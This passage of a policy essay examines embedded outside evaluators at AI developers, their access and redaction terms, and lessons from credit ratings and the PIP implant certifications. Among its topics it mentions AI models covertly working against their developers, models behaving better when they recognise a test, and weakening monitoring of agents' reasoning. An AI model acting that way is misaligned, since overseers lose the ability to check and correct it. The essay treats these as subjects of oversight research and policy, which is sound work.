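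The November finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace, but it may not have been unwelcome. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may like to hear that a company is speeding up. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him defending them because the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a good one if the acceleration is as dangerous as METR fears, but outsiders can't tell which reason explains which redaction.

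### The September pledges

McCandlish distinguished that study from a larger promise. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and proposed embedded evaluators as the first step. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and promised "employee-like access". A few days later OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

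The evaluators quickly set out what they thought such promises should mean. On 18 September their trade group published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They asked every frontier developer to accept five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. No developer owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or pays them according to what they find.
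- Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them make their disagreements public.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. They can speak to the developer's board without a filter, and the developer can redact their reports only for a limited time and to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- Developers don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive such conclusions.
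- Evaluators get the access of a highly privileged employee, including candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Evaluators stand to gain from these terms, so the letter is partly a bargaining position, but that doesn't make its conditions unreasonable. The fourth condition directly addresses the problem METR described in its pilot, and the right to speak to the board would let an evaluator report findings there that it couldn't publish.

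As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Competent evaluators are scarce, and this ban would have forced the best of them to choose a single company.

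Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that the account did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It did reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports and said it only redacted confidential information. One of the sources said Anthropic's position in the talks had shifted by 8 October.

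### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's terms

Anthropic announced its arrangements with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, desks and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify it. It also keeps the team separate from METR's other researchers, including those working with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

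Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The top level, which METR has, adds employee-like access. SecureBio started at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review. Anthropic was still working out its arrangement with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, which will test models and check whether they behave as intended.

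OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. They can use some of the resources its researchers have, such as source code, training data and saved versions of models from different stages of training, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each has a separate job:

- Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to look for models that covertly work against their developers. It will examine whether training rewarded such subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
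- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second test of its monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

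The table compares the Forum's conditions with Anthropic's terms for METR and OpenAI's terms for its assessors, mainly Apollo, whose terms are the best documented.

| | Forum's minimum | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff contact | Candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague in alignment | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may speak to, and Apollo can suggest names |
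| Systems | The same as senior employees who assess similar risks | Roughly the same as internal risk teams, with three exceptions | Agreed models, data and time periods |
| Payment | None that depends on the findings | METR accepts none | METR accepts none; no public figures for the others |
| Redaction | Temporary, and only for critical interests | Narrow categories fixed in advance, which METR can challenge publicly | Confidential information, but not because it is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |
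| Publication | Full editorial control for the evaluator | Anthropic can't veto findings on risks, incidents or practices | Apollo publishes two reports, with limits on what it can take from staff conversations |

Suppose an engineer mentions to an evaluator over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend during training. At Anthropic, METR could publish this as an incident finding unless the details fell into one of the fixed categories for redaction. At OpenAI, Apollo could publish it only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI declined and the relevant records lay outside the agreed scope, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and that its own conclusions were weaker as a result. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes these terms from Apollo's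 announcement.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for some rule of this kind, because people misremember things in casual conversation and an evaluator shouldn't publish rumours. But OpenAI would have to confirm a story that embarrasses it.

Payment matters less for METR than for the others. It takes no fees and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, according to its fundraising page, *METR*. But its free access to models still gives it a reason to value a developer's goodwill. Anthropic says its evaluators should own no stake in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. The Forum's condition is stricter for a consultancy such as Accenture, because any other significant business with Anthropic would disqualify it.

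Goodfire's independence is harder to assess. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like contracting. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But helping a client debug its training runs is a different job from telling the public whether those runs are safe.

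Anthropic's terms for METR come fairly close to the Forum's minimum, but its terms for SecureBio don't, because SecureBio needs approval to publish and so lacks editorial control. Press accounts of the two programmes mention no promise by either company to let evaluators speak to its board or to protect their funding after a harsh report. Transluce's chief executive and its head of governance both signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted an arrangement that, according to Mother Jones, limits it to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. Evaluators who know what terms they want may still accept worse ones when the alternative is no access.

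### Employee-like access and its critics

Critics compared OpenAI's programme with what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks free conversation matters because staff can point out what evaluators have missed.

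Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research teams. It also pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) links to a post of 1 October in which Apollo argued that embedded evaluators need "persistent, deep access". The pilot Apollo accepted lasts four months and covers only agreed claims, models and periods, although Apollo called it an ambitious first step, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

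OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

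The critics are right that the programme falls short of the promise of employee-like access, since OpenAI chooses which staff evaluators can talk to and keeps them off its messaging system. The access is still considerable. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol only as a finished model, but it can now examine records and saved versions from a training run. Mowshowitz similarly welcomes the programme and considers the partners credible, but notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

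### The October dismissals

OpenAI's relations with evaluators were already a subject of public dispute. Around the start of October it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job, and he believes OpenAI really fired him for repeatedly warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3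 AI safety researchers* (2026). The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the three said in a joint letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI answered on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It said it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns and was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It gave no details of the breach. A company may have good legal reasons for silence about former employees, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found, so people outside OpenAI cannot resolve the dispute on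 this evidence.

An OpenAI engineer who hears that the company dismissed METR's main contact over his dealings with METR, and never learns what he did wrong, has a reason to say less to the next evaluator, even if the company was right. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI can repair the damage only by showing its staff, over time and with some sacrifice, that working with outsiders is safe for their careers.

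The three researchers had asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed auditors and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Its November list of approved contacts makes clear which employees are approved, and an employee on the list is probably safer than Korbak was. But OpenAI chooses who is on it, and an employee with an unwelcome story may well be left off. When OpenAI announced the programme, Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

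### Would a legal right of access solve this?

For years, METR has wanted a firmer guarantee of access than developers' goodwill. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it called for "formal arrangements and access commitments" and said it did not yet have them. Anthropic's terms are such a commitment, but Anthropic wrote them and can presumably change them. The company compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

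If the law guaranteed access, a developer couldn't quietly withdraw from a study or punish a harsh report by cutting off access. Evaluators would have much less reason to accept doubtful redactions or drop unflattering claims. The best argument for binding access rights is that they would remove the pressure METR described.

A right of access alone doesn't make evaluators independent of developers. In Illinois the developer hires its auditor, so an auditor with excellent access may still worry about losing next year's contract. Pooled funding or random assignment of auditors might solve that problem.

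A right to documents also helps only an evaluator who knows that the documents exist. METR and Redwood noticed gaps in OpenAI's transcripts and asked for more, but they could have missed a gap that left no trace. Employees often know about such gaps, so METR proposed interviewing staff privately. It made the proposal the day before Anthropic announced its terms. A law could protect employees who speak to evaluators, but it would not prevent a dispute like the one at OpenAI, which says it dismissed people for something else. A court would have to determine the company's motive.

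Even with complete access, a small team may not be able to read everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people can't audit a frontier AI laboratory, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. After only six days on site, the Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

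Evaluators with a right to see material don't necessarily have a right to publish it. McCandlish's concern about giving rivals a roadmap would be just as valid if the law had required Anthropic to give METR access. Somebody would still have to decide whether a redaction protects a dangerous secret or the company's reputation. METR can publicly object to Anthropic's redactions without revealing what was removed, but readers then learn of a dispute they can't judge. An official with the full text could judge it, but under the Illinois law the state receives the redacted version.

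## What goes wrong when evaluators become gatekeepers?

As evaluators gain better access, governments, insurers and customers will have more reason to base rules on their findings. Credit ratings are the best-known example of where this can lead. Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, usually from AAA at the top to D for default. The agencies call these grades opinions and argue that the law protects them as free speech, but for decades American regulators used them to decide which bonds some investors could hold.

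### Ratings as a regulatory licence

When John Moody began grading railway bonds in 1909, investors could follow his view or ignore it. From the mid-1970s, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and other regulators increasingly wrote rules that depended on the grades of a few approved agencies. In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, the law professor Frank Partnoy (1999) argued that these rules gave the agencies something new to sell, which he called a "regulatory license". This is a valuable right created when a private body, rather than the regulator, determines what a legal rule does in practice.

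One such rule applied to money market funds, which hold supposedly very safe short-term debt. It required them to keep 97% of their securities in the top short-term rating category (Partnoy 2017, *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*). If a company could save $2 million a year by borrowing from these funds, it would pay up to that much each year for the top rating, even if every fund manager thought the rating was uninformative.

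Partnoy thinks this explains how the agencies grew richer while their ratings became less informative. Low-rated borrowers did default more often, but he points out that agencies often downgraded a borrower only after its troubles were public. Claire Hill, another legal scholar, disputed his theory in 2004 and defended the agencies as a good source of information.

At least one agency said it didn't want this role. In 1995 Thomas McGuire, an executive at Moody's, told an SEC event that regulators' use of ratings was causing a "chronic sickness" in his business. Partnoy found the complaint odd because the rules protected the approved agencies from competition. He suggested that Moody's may have expected to do better without the rules. Regulators went on using the ratings anyway. An AI evaluator that insists it only measures may have just as little control over what others do with its results.

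Official approval also kept competitors out. According to the economist Lawrence White (2009), the SEC created the category of approved rating agencies in 1975, and by the end of 2000 only three agencies were in it: Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch.

The companies and banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings. The three agencies' combined annual revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly because they rated more complex financial products, according to an investigation by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The committee's exhibits include an internal S&P email from August 2006 about people "so beholden to their top issuers for revenue" that they had developed a kind of Stockholm syndrome.

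Many of these products were bundles of American home loans. In 2006, Moody's gave its AAA grade to 9,029 mortgage securities, more than 30 every working day. They were worth $869 billion, and 83% of them later lost the grade. Phil Angelides (2010) gave these figures as chairman of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which examined the causes of the 2008 crisis. The commission called the agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown". It found that investors often relied on ratings blindly and that rules sometimes required them to use ratings.

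The 83% figure doesn't show how much of the failure came from issuers paying for ratings. A downgraded bond may still pay in full, and honest raters with a bad model would also have been wrong about thousands of similar securities. Partnoy had warned before the crisis that the agencies used crude models of how loans default together. The rules made such mistakes more dangerous, because an investor that doubted a rating could still use it to satisfy a regulator.

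### Did removing the references work?

In 2010 Congress tried to end federal regulators' reliance on credit ratings. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their regulations with other standards, as Mollengarden explains in *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self Reliance*.

Partnoy considers the banking regulators the best example of success. They told banks to investigate borrowers themselves. A bank may still consult a rating, but it has to weigh other evidence and make the final decision itself. The SEC replaced the 97% rule with a requirement that each fund's board determine that a security carries minimal credit risk.

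Ratings remained in use elsewhere. Federal law still required two investment-grade ratings for some highway finance, and in 2016 the Federal Communications Commission adopted a new rule with a rating cut-off. The Act didn't change state laws or international rules on bank capital, and many investors kept ratings in their own policies. CalPERS, California's public pension fund, increased its reliance on ratings in 2015 by naming Moody's, S&P and Fitch as the only outside agencies it would accept. Moody's shares gained about 355% between July 2010, when the Act became law, and January 2017, compared with 112% for the S&P 500 index.

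The ratings don't seem to have improved either. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, whose 2015 study Partnoy cites, found that after the Act the agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and that investors learned less from their downgrades. They suggested that tighter regulation had caused this, because an agency that fears punishment for missing a default has a reason to warn too often. Partnoy isn't convinced, because the Act added oversight and legal liability while it removed the references, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of either.

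Partnoy blames stickiness, meaning that people who have built their routines around a measure find it hard to stop using it. CalPERS may not be an example of this, though. No federal rule made the fund name those agencies, so it may simply have found their grades convenient and easy to defend. Either way, a legislature that writes an AI evaluator's score into law shouldn't assume that repealing the law will end the score's influence.

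### The certificate behind the PIP implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. EU law required an accredited outside organisation, called a notified body, to assess PIP's quality system before it could sell the implants. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, which certified the system. French authorities discovered the industrial silicone in 2010.

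A TÜV organisation has less authority as a notified body for medical products than it has in German car inspection. Langenbucher explains that a TÜV organisation acting as a notified body has no delegated state power and only agrees, in a private contract with the manufacturer, to check whether the product complies with safety law.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that the company would have noticed the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices or go through the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court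 left it to national law to decide when a notified body that failed in its duties would owe patients compensation.

Patients care about what is in an implant and could reasonably think the certifier had checked, but under the ruling TÜV Rheinland could do its job without opening one. It had to look harder only if there was evidence of a problem, which a manufacturer committing fraud tries to hide.

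The rating agencies had more power than the quality of their judgement justified. The problem with implants was nearly the opposite, because TÜV Rheinland had a narrow duty but its certificate looked much broader. Both failures could occur in AI.

### False reassurance

An audit under Illinois's new law resembles the PIP certificate more than a credit rating. Because the auditor doesn't have to test a model, a developer with a weak safety framework could pass while selling a dangerous product. The auditor's right to see internal documents might at least help reveal deception.

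Something like this has already happened with simpler AI systems. A 2021 New York City law requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* concludes that the law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote that paper, had earlier argued more generally in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025) that vague terms such as "audit" allow "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but ignores the real risks.

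False reassurance about frontier models is mostly a fear so far, partly because nobody certifies them. But readers can mistake a test result for a certificate, as some did when they took METR's early tests for audits. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it creates the same problem as a factory that cleans up for an announced inspection, though nobody at the developer has to be dishonest.

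### Shopping for a lenient assessor

Issuers of mortgage securities could engage in ratings shopping, which meant asking several rating agencies what grade they would give and hiring the most generous. Coffee's *Ratings Reform* (2011) cites a study by Benmelech and Dlugosz that criticised this practice.

A developer that can shop around for a tester may get a dangerous model certified even if every tester is honest. Suppose a developer needs a certificate to sell a dangerous model, and each tester independently has a 20% chance of missing the danger. If the developer can try three testers in private and show only the best result, the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With five testers it is 67%. Real testers tend to make the same mistakes, which would lower these figures, but lenient testers would also win more customers, which would raise them.

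No public information about Anthropic's and OpenAI's evaluator programmes shows that either company chose a tester for its leniency. This isn't strong evidence that neither did, because a developer that quietly tried a second tester would have no obvious reason to disclose it. Developers also have little reason to look for a lenient tester while they can launch a model with a bad result or no outside result.

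A legal reward for a good result would give developers a reason to seek a lenient auditor. The legal presumption in the 2025 draft of California's SB 813 would have come close to a regulatory licence, because developers would have wanted the certificate for its legal benefit even if it revealed nothing about safety. Developers have much less to gain from a lenient auditor under the milder law that California passed.

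CNBC (2026) reported that Andrew Freedman of Fathom worries that evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue will "start rubber-stamping stuff", and that he thinks government oversight is the answer. Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act, which would license verifiers, so he is defending his own design. His worry is reasonable, but government oversight may not solve the problem. The SEC approved the big credit rating agencies, and its approval helped make their ratings valuable whether or not they were accurate.

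### Softened findings

Even without any power over releases, evaluators have already softened some findings, at least slightly. METR said that its dependence on good relations with developers had affected some decisions in its pilot study, including which unflattering claims it left out. METR takes no fees from developers, so banning evaluators from taking payment from the companies they test wouldn't remove this pressure.

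Some evaluators depend less on AI developers than others. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, an author from Redwood Research writes that his organisation doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers, and that losing them would be "by no means an existential threat". Redwood can therefore be blunter than an evaluator whose main work requires access to unreleased models.

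The traditional answer to this problem is reputation. An auditor with 200 equally large clients loses half a percent of its business if it drops a dishonest one, but could lose far more if the other 199 stopped trusting it. Langenbucher notes that this protection fails when one client becomes too important or when outsiders can't tell afterwards that the gatekeeper was wrong. Both conditions are common in AI. An evaluator that works inside four developers loses a quarter of its hosts if one shuts it out, and if nobody misuses a model, outsiders may never learn that the evaluator was wrong to call it safe.

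If evaluators controlled releases, developers would have much more to gain by pressing them to soften their findings. But the false warnings after Dodd-Frank suggest that evaluators could also overstate dangers. A verifier that would lose its licence for missing a danger, but suffer nothing for a false alarm, would probably raise more false alarms. No verifier yet works under such a rule, so it is unknown whether this will happen with AI.

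### A few small organisations

AI evaluation is already concentrated in a few organisations. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Kevin Werbach of the Wharton School told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now". An error in METR's methods could affect what the public learns about two leading developers at once, much as credit rating agencies using similar models gave investors the same wrong answer about mortgages.

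AI evaluation is concentrated for a different reason. Government approval helped keep rivals out of credit rating, while AI evaluation is small mainly because it is new and depends on scarce skills and private access. It is also growing quickly. In August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in the same year and raised $40 million.

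Rules intended to make evaluators reliable could slow this growth. The Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business* argues that Dodd-Frank's tougher registration and reporting rules made it more expensive to start a rating agency, and that three firms still dominate. Reason, a free-market think tank, tends to oppose such rules, but the mechanism is plausible. A licence for AI verifiers would favour organisations that can afford lawyers, and many of the most experienced testers work for small nonprofits.

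### Appeals and small developers

A bad rating could cost a borrower a great deal. When Moody's and S&P downgraded $1.1 billion of Chrysler's debt in 1991, the company's interest costs rose by $38 million a year, according to Partnoy. A downgrade can also be partly self-fulfilling, because higher interest payments leave the borrower with less money to repay its debts.

A gatekeeper that wrongly blocks a model may never discover its mistake. In March 2026 METR was more confident about Claude Opus 4.6 partly because the public had already used it for weeks without a major incident. If METR had kept the model off the market, that evidence would not exist. A gatekeeper would therefore learn about some of the dangerous models it let through, but about few of the safe ones it stopped. This is a strong argument for an appeal that includes a second test.

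No private evaluator has yet used this kind of power over a frontier model. The clearest AI case of power without a proper appeal is the suspension of Fable 5 by government officials.

Small developers would find a gate harder to pass than large ones. If an assessment costs $2 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of it on the test, while a company with $20 million spends 10%. Legal liability could make this worse. Suppose an evaluator has to pay $100 million whenever a model it approved causes a certain kind of harm. Careful developers have a 1% chance of causing it and careless ones a 9% chance, but the evaluator can't tell them apart. If half its clients are careful and half are careless, it has to charge everyone $5 million to cover its expected losses, although the expected loss from a careful developer is only $1 million. Langenbucher describes this problem in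 the debate over auditors' liability. A start-up with no track record would have particular trouble proving that it is careful.

The concern that private evaluation will disadvantage small developers is still only a fear, because Illinois's audit requirement applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Small developers already face a similar disadvantage under the government's secret review framework, which large companies have read but most open-source developers have not.

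### The dispute over effective altruism

Some critics reject the current evaluators, including individuals at METR, because of their ties to effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has devoted much effort to the danger that AI could cause a catastrophe. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives also consider the evaluators too close to the leading AI companies.

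Curi gives two examples of personal ties. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. The other example is an Anthropic employee who recently left to work at METR. METR said that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at a developer are well placed to test its models.

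These answers deal fairly well with money and with a formal conflict of interest during the investigation. They don't deal with friendship or shared beliefs, which are harder to disclose. The field is so small that banning people with such ties would exclude much of its expertise.

The two accusations also imply different errors. An evaluator who already strongly expects an AI catastrophe might exaggerate the danger, while one with friends at the developers might understate it. METR's published conclusions about catastrophic risk have been mostly reassuring, which counts somewhat against the first accusation. But these conclusions don't refute either accusation, because a biased evaluator can still reach the right conclusion.

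An evaluator's beliefs matter more when developers need its approval. Readers who think METR worries too much can discount its interpretation and look at its data. A developer that needed METR's approval couldn't do this, and could fairly complain if it had no say in how much risk METR would accept. But a rule that excluded everyone with a known concern about catastrophe would also favour one view of risk, because it would select evaluators who worry less.

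Commercial evaluators have fewer ties to the movement but more ties to customers. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI for its clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations focus on performance and don't measure, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. He may be right, but he has a commercial interest in the claim because Booz Allen sells an alternative. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, which would replace ideological ties with direct competition.

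### The cost of evaluators without power

All these dangers would disappear if nobody relied on evaluators, but developers would then judge their own models unchecked. *Independent Evaluations*, from the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, points out that companies may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would, and that other fields have found independent checks necessary. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' voluntary transparency is good but "only based on their goodwill".

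The release of gpt-oss is some evidence of what evaluators can't do without power. OpenAI twice declined to give METR its criteria for rating the model as highly dangerous, then released the model, which it can never recall. This did no harm if OpenAI's judgement was sound, but METR had no way to find out if it wasn't, or to delay the release. A developer can also gain public trust by inviting outsiders in and then set aside their recommendations.

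The PIP case supports giving evaluators more power to investigate, though not necessarily more power to decide. Patients would probably have been better off if TÜV Rheinland had been required to inspect without warning, test implants and compare the amount of silicone PIP bought with the number of implants it sold. The credit-rating case mainly shows the danger of giving legal force to a judgement that investors should have been free to reject.

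### Where the precedents mislead

A bond either pays or defaults, so anyone can eventually check a rating agency's record. In a study of American corporate bonds from 1900 to 1943, cited by Partnoy, about 10% of those with Moody's top grade defaulted, compared with over 40% of those graded Ba. AI evaluators have no comparable record. Suppose they call 30 models safe and no catastrophe follows. If the models' risks were equal and independent, that result would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk as high as nearly 10% for each model. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 models without a catastrophe, and by then the models would have little in common with the first ones.

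TÜV Rheinland also knew what an approved implant should contain. AI evaluators have no settled list of what a safe model must do, and NTIA notes that AI audits will need criteria for both the audit and the auditor. Even a careful AI evaluator may miss a problem because it has no good standard to apply. Punishing evaluators for every miss, as some scholars propose for financial gatekeepers, would therefore punish many honest mistakes.

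Partnoy's remedy for credit ratings wouldn't work for AI either. He wanted regulators to use credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand from a risky borrower, because these prices combine the judgements of many people with money at stake and change faster than ratings. No market sets a price on the chance that a model will help somebody build a weapon. Insurance premiums may come closest, but insurers lack a long record of AI losses to base them on and might have to ask the evaluators about the risk.

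## Which institutional designs could keep measurement honest and decisions accountable?

The rating agencies and TÜV Rheinland failed partly because of rules they did not write. AI evaluation is new enough that legislators can still choose better rules. California's governor, for example, asked a group of experts to recommend in November 2026 whether the most advanced developers should have to embed evaluators, and whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

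### Four ways to divide the work

Most proposals are versions or mixtures of four designs.

| Design | Who measures? | Who decides on release? | Who pays? | Who can appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer decides | Outside evaluators, who publish their findings | The developer | Donors or the developer | Nobody; the developer can reply in public |
| Public authority decides | Evaluators who report to the authority | The authority | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | The developer, in court |
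| Licensed verifier | A private firm with a government licence | The developer, but the firm's certificate has legal effect | Usually the developer | The developer, to the licensing office |
| Investigative body | A public body that can demand evidence | The developer or a regulator | Taxpayers | There is no order to appeal against; the developer can dispute the report |

Developers made the final decision in most of the evaluations of 2025 and 2026. The Frontier Model Forum defends this by arguing that a company's own teams know its systems best. That is a good reason to keep internal testing, but it doesn't explain why the company that profits from a launch should also judge the evidence against it. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024) reports that Deb Raji, who has worked as an AI auditor, told a 2024 workshop that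 auditors have little protection against retaliation and that the companies they audit face little accountability.

A public authority would separate the measurer from the decider, much as many people remember the 1983 report on chemical risk doing. The think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to accredit and oversee independent assessors, and it wants public grants and competitions to help the market grow. Unlike developers and evaluators, officials answer to courts and, indirectly, to voters.

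Governments can redirect or close their evaluators. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes how the Commerce Secretary turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025 and moved its focus from safety towards competitiveness and national security. Another federal unit, the Office of Evaluation Sciences, completed more than 120 evaluations of government programmes from 2015 onwards but no longer exists. Congress could make an evaluator harder to abolish by creating it by statute.

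Supporters of licensed verifiers take financial auditing as their model. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* recounts how the United States built shared accounting standards, licences for accountants, an oversight board and clear liability over decades, usually after a crisis. This history supports Fathom's view that trustworthy private checking needs public rules. But a licence isn't enough, since a licensed firm had approved Enron's accounts. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, warns of capture and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from competitors.

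The model for an investigative body is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents in the United States. Its investigators can demand records and testimony. They publish the probable cause and recommend changes, but they can't ground an aircraft or fine an airline. The Secretary of Transportation must answer the board's recommendations within 90 days and explain any refusal. Federal law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight over the wording.

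An AI version of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could have demanded the transcripts that METR and Redwood Research had to request from OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. It would be less useful before a launch, because the NTSB normally starts work after something has gone wrong. If a developer releases a dangerous model for anyone to download, a later report can't undo the release.

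### The Gujarat experiment

In three of these designs, the developer may pay the evaluator or control its access. The best evidence on handling this conflict of interest comes from factories in India.

The state of Gujarat requires certain polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions. Plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative over two years. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 in the old one.

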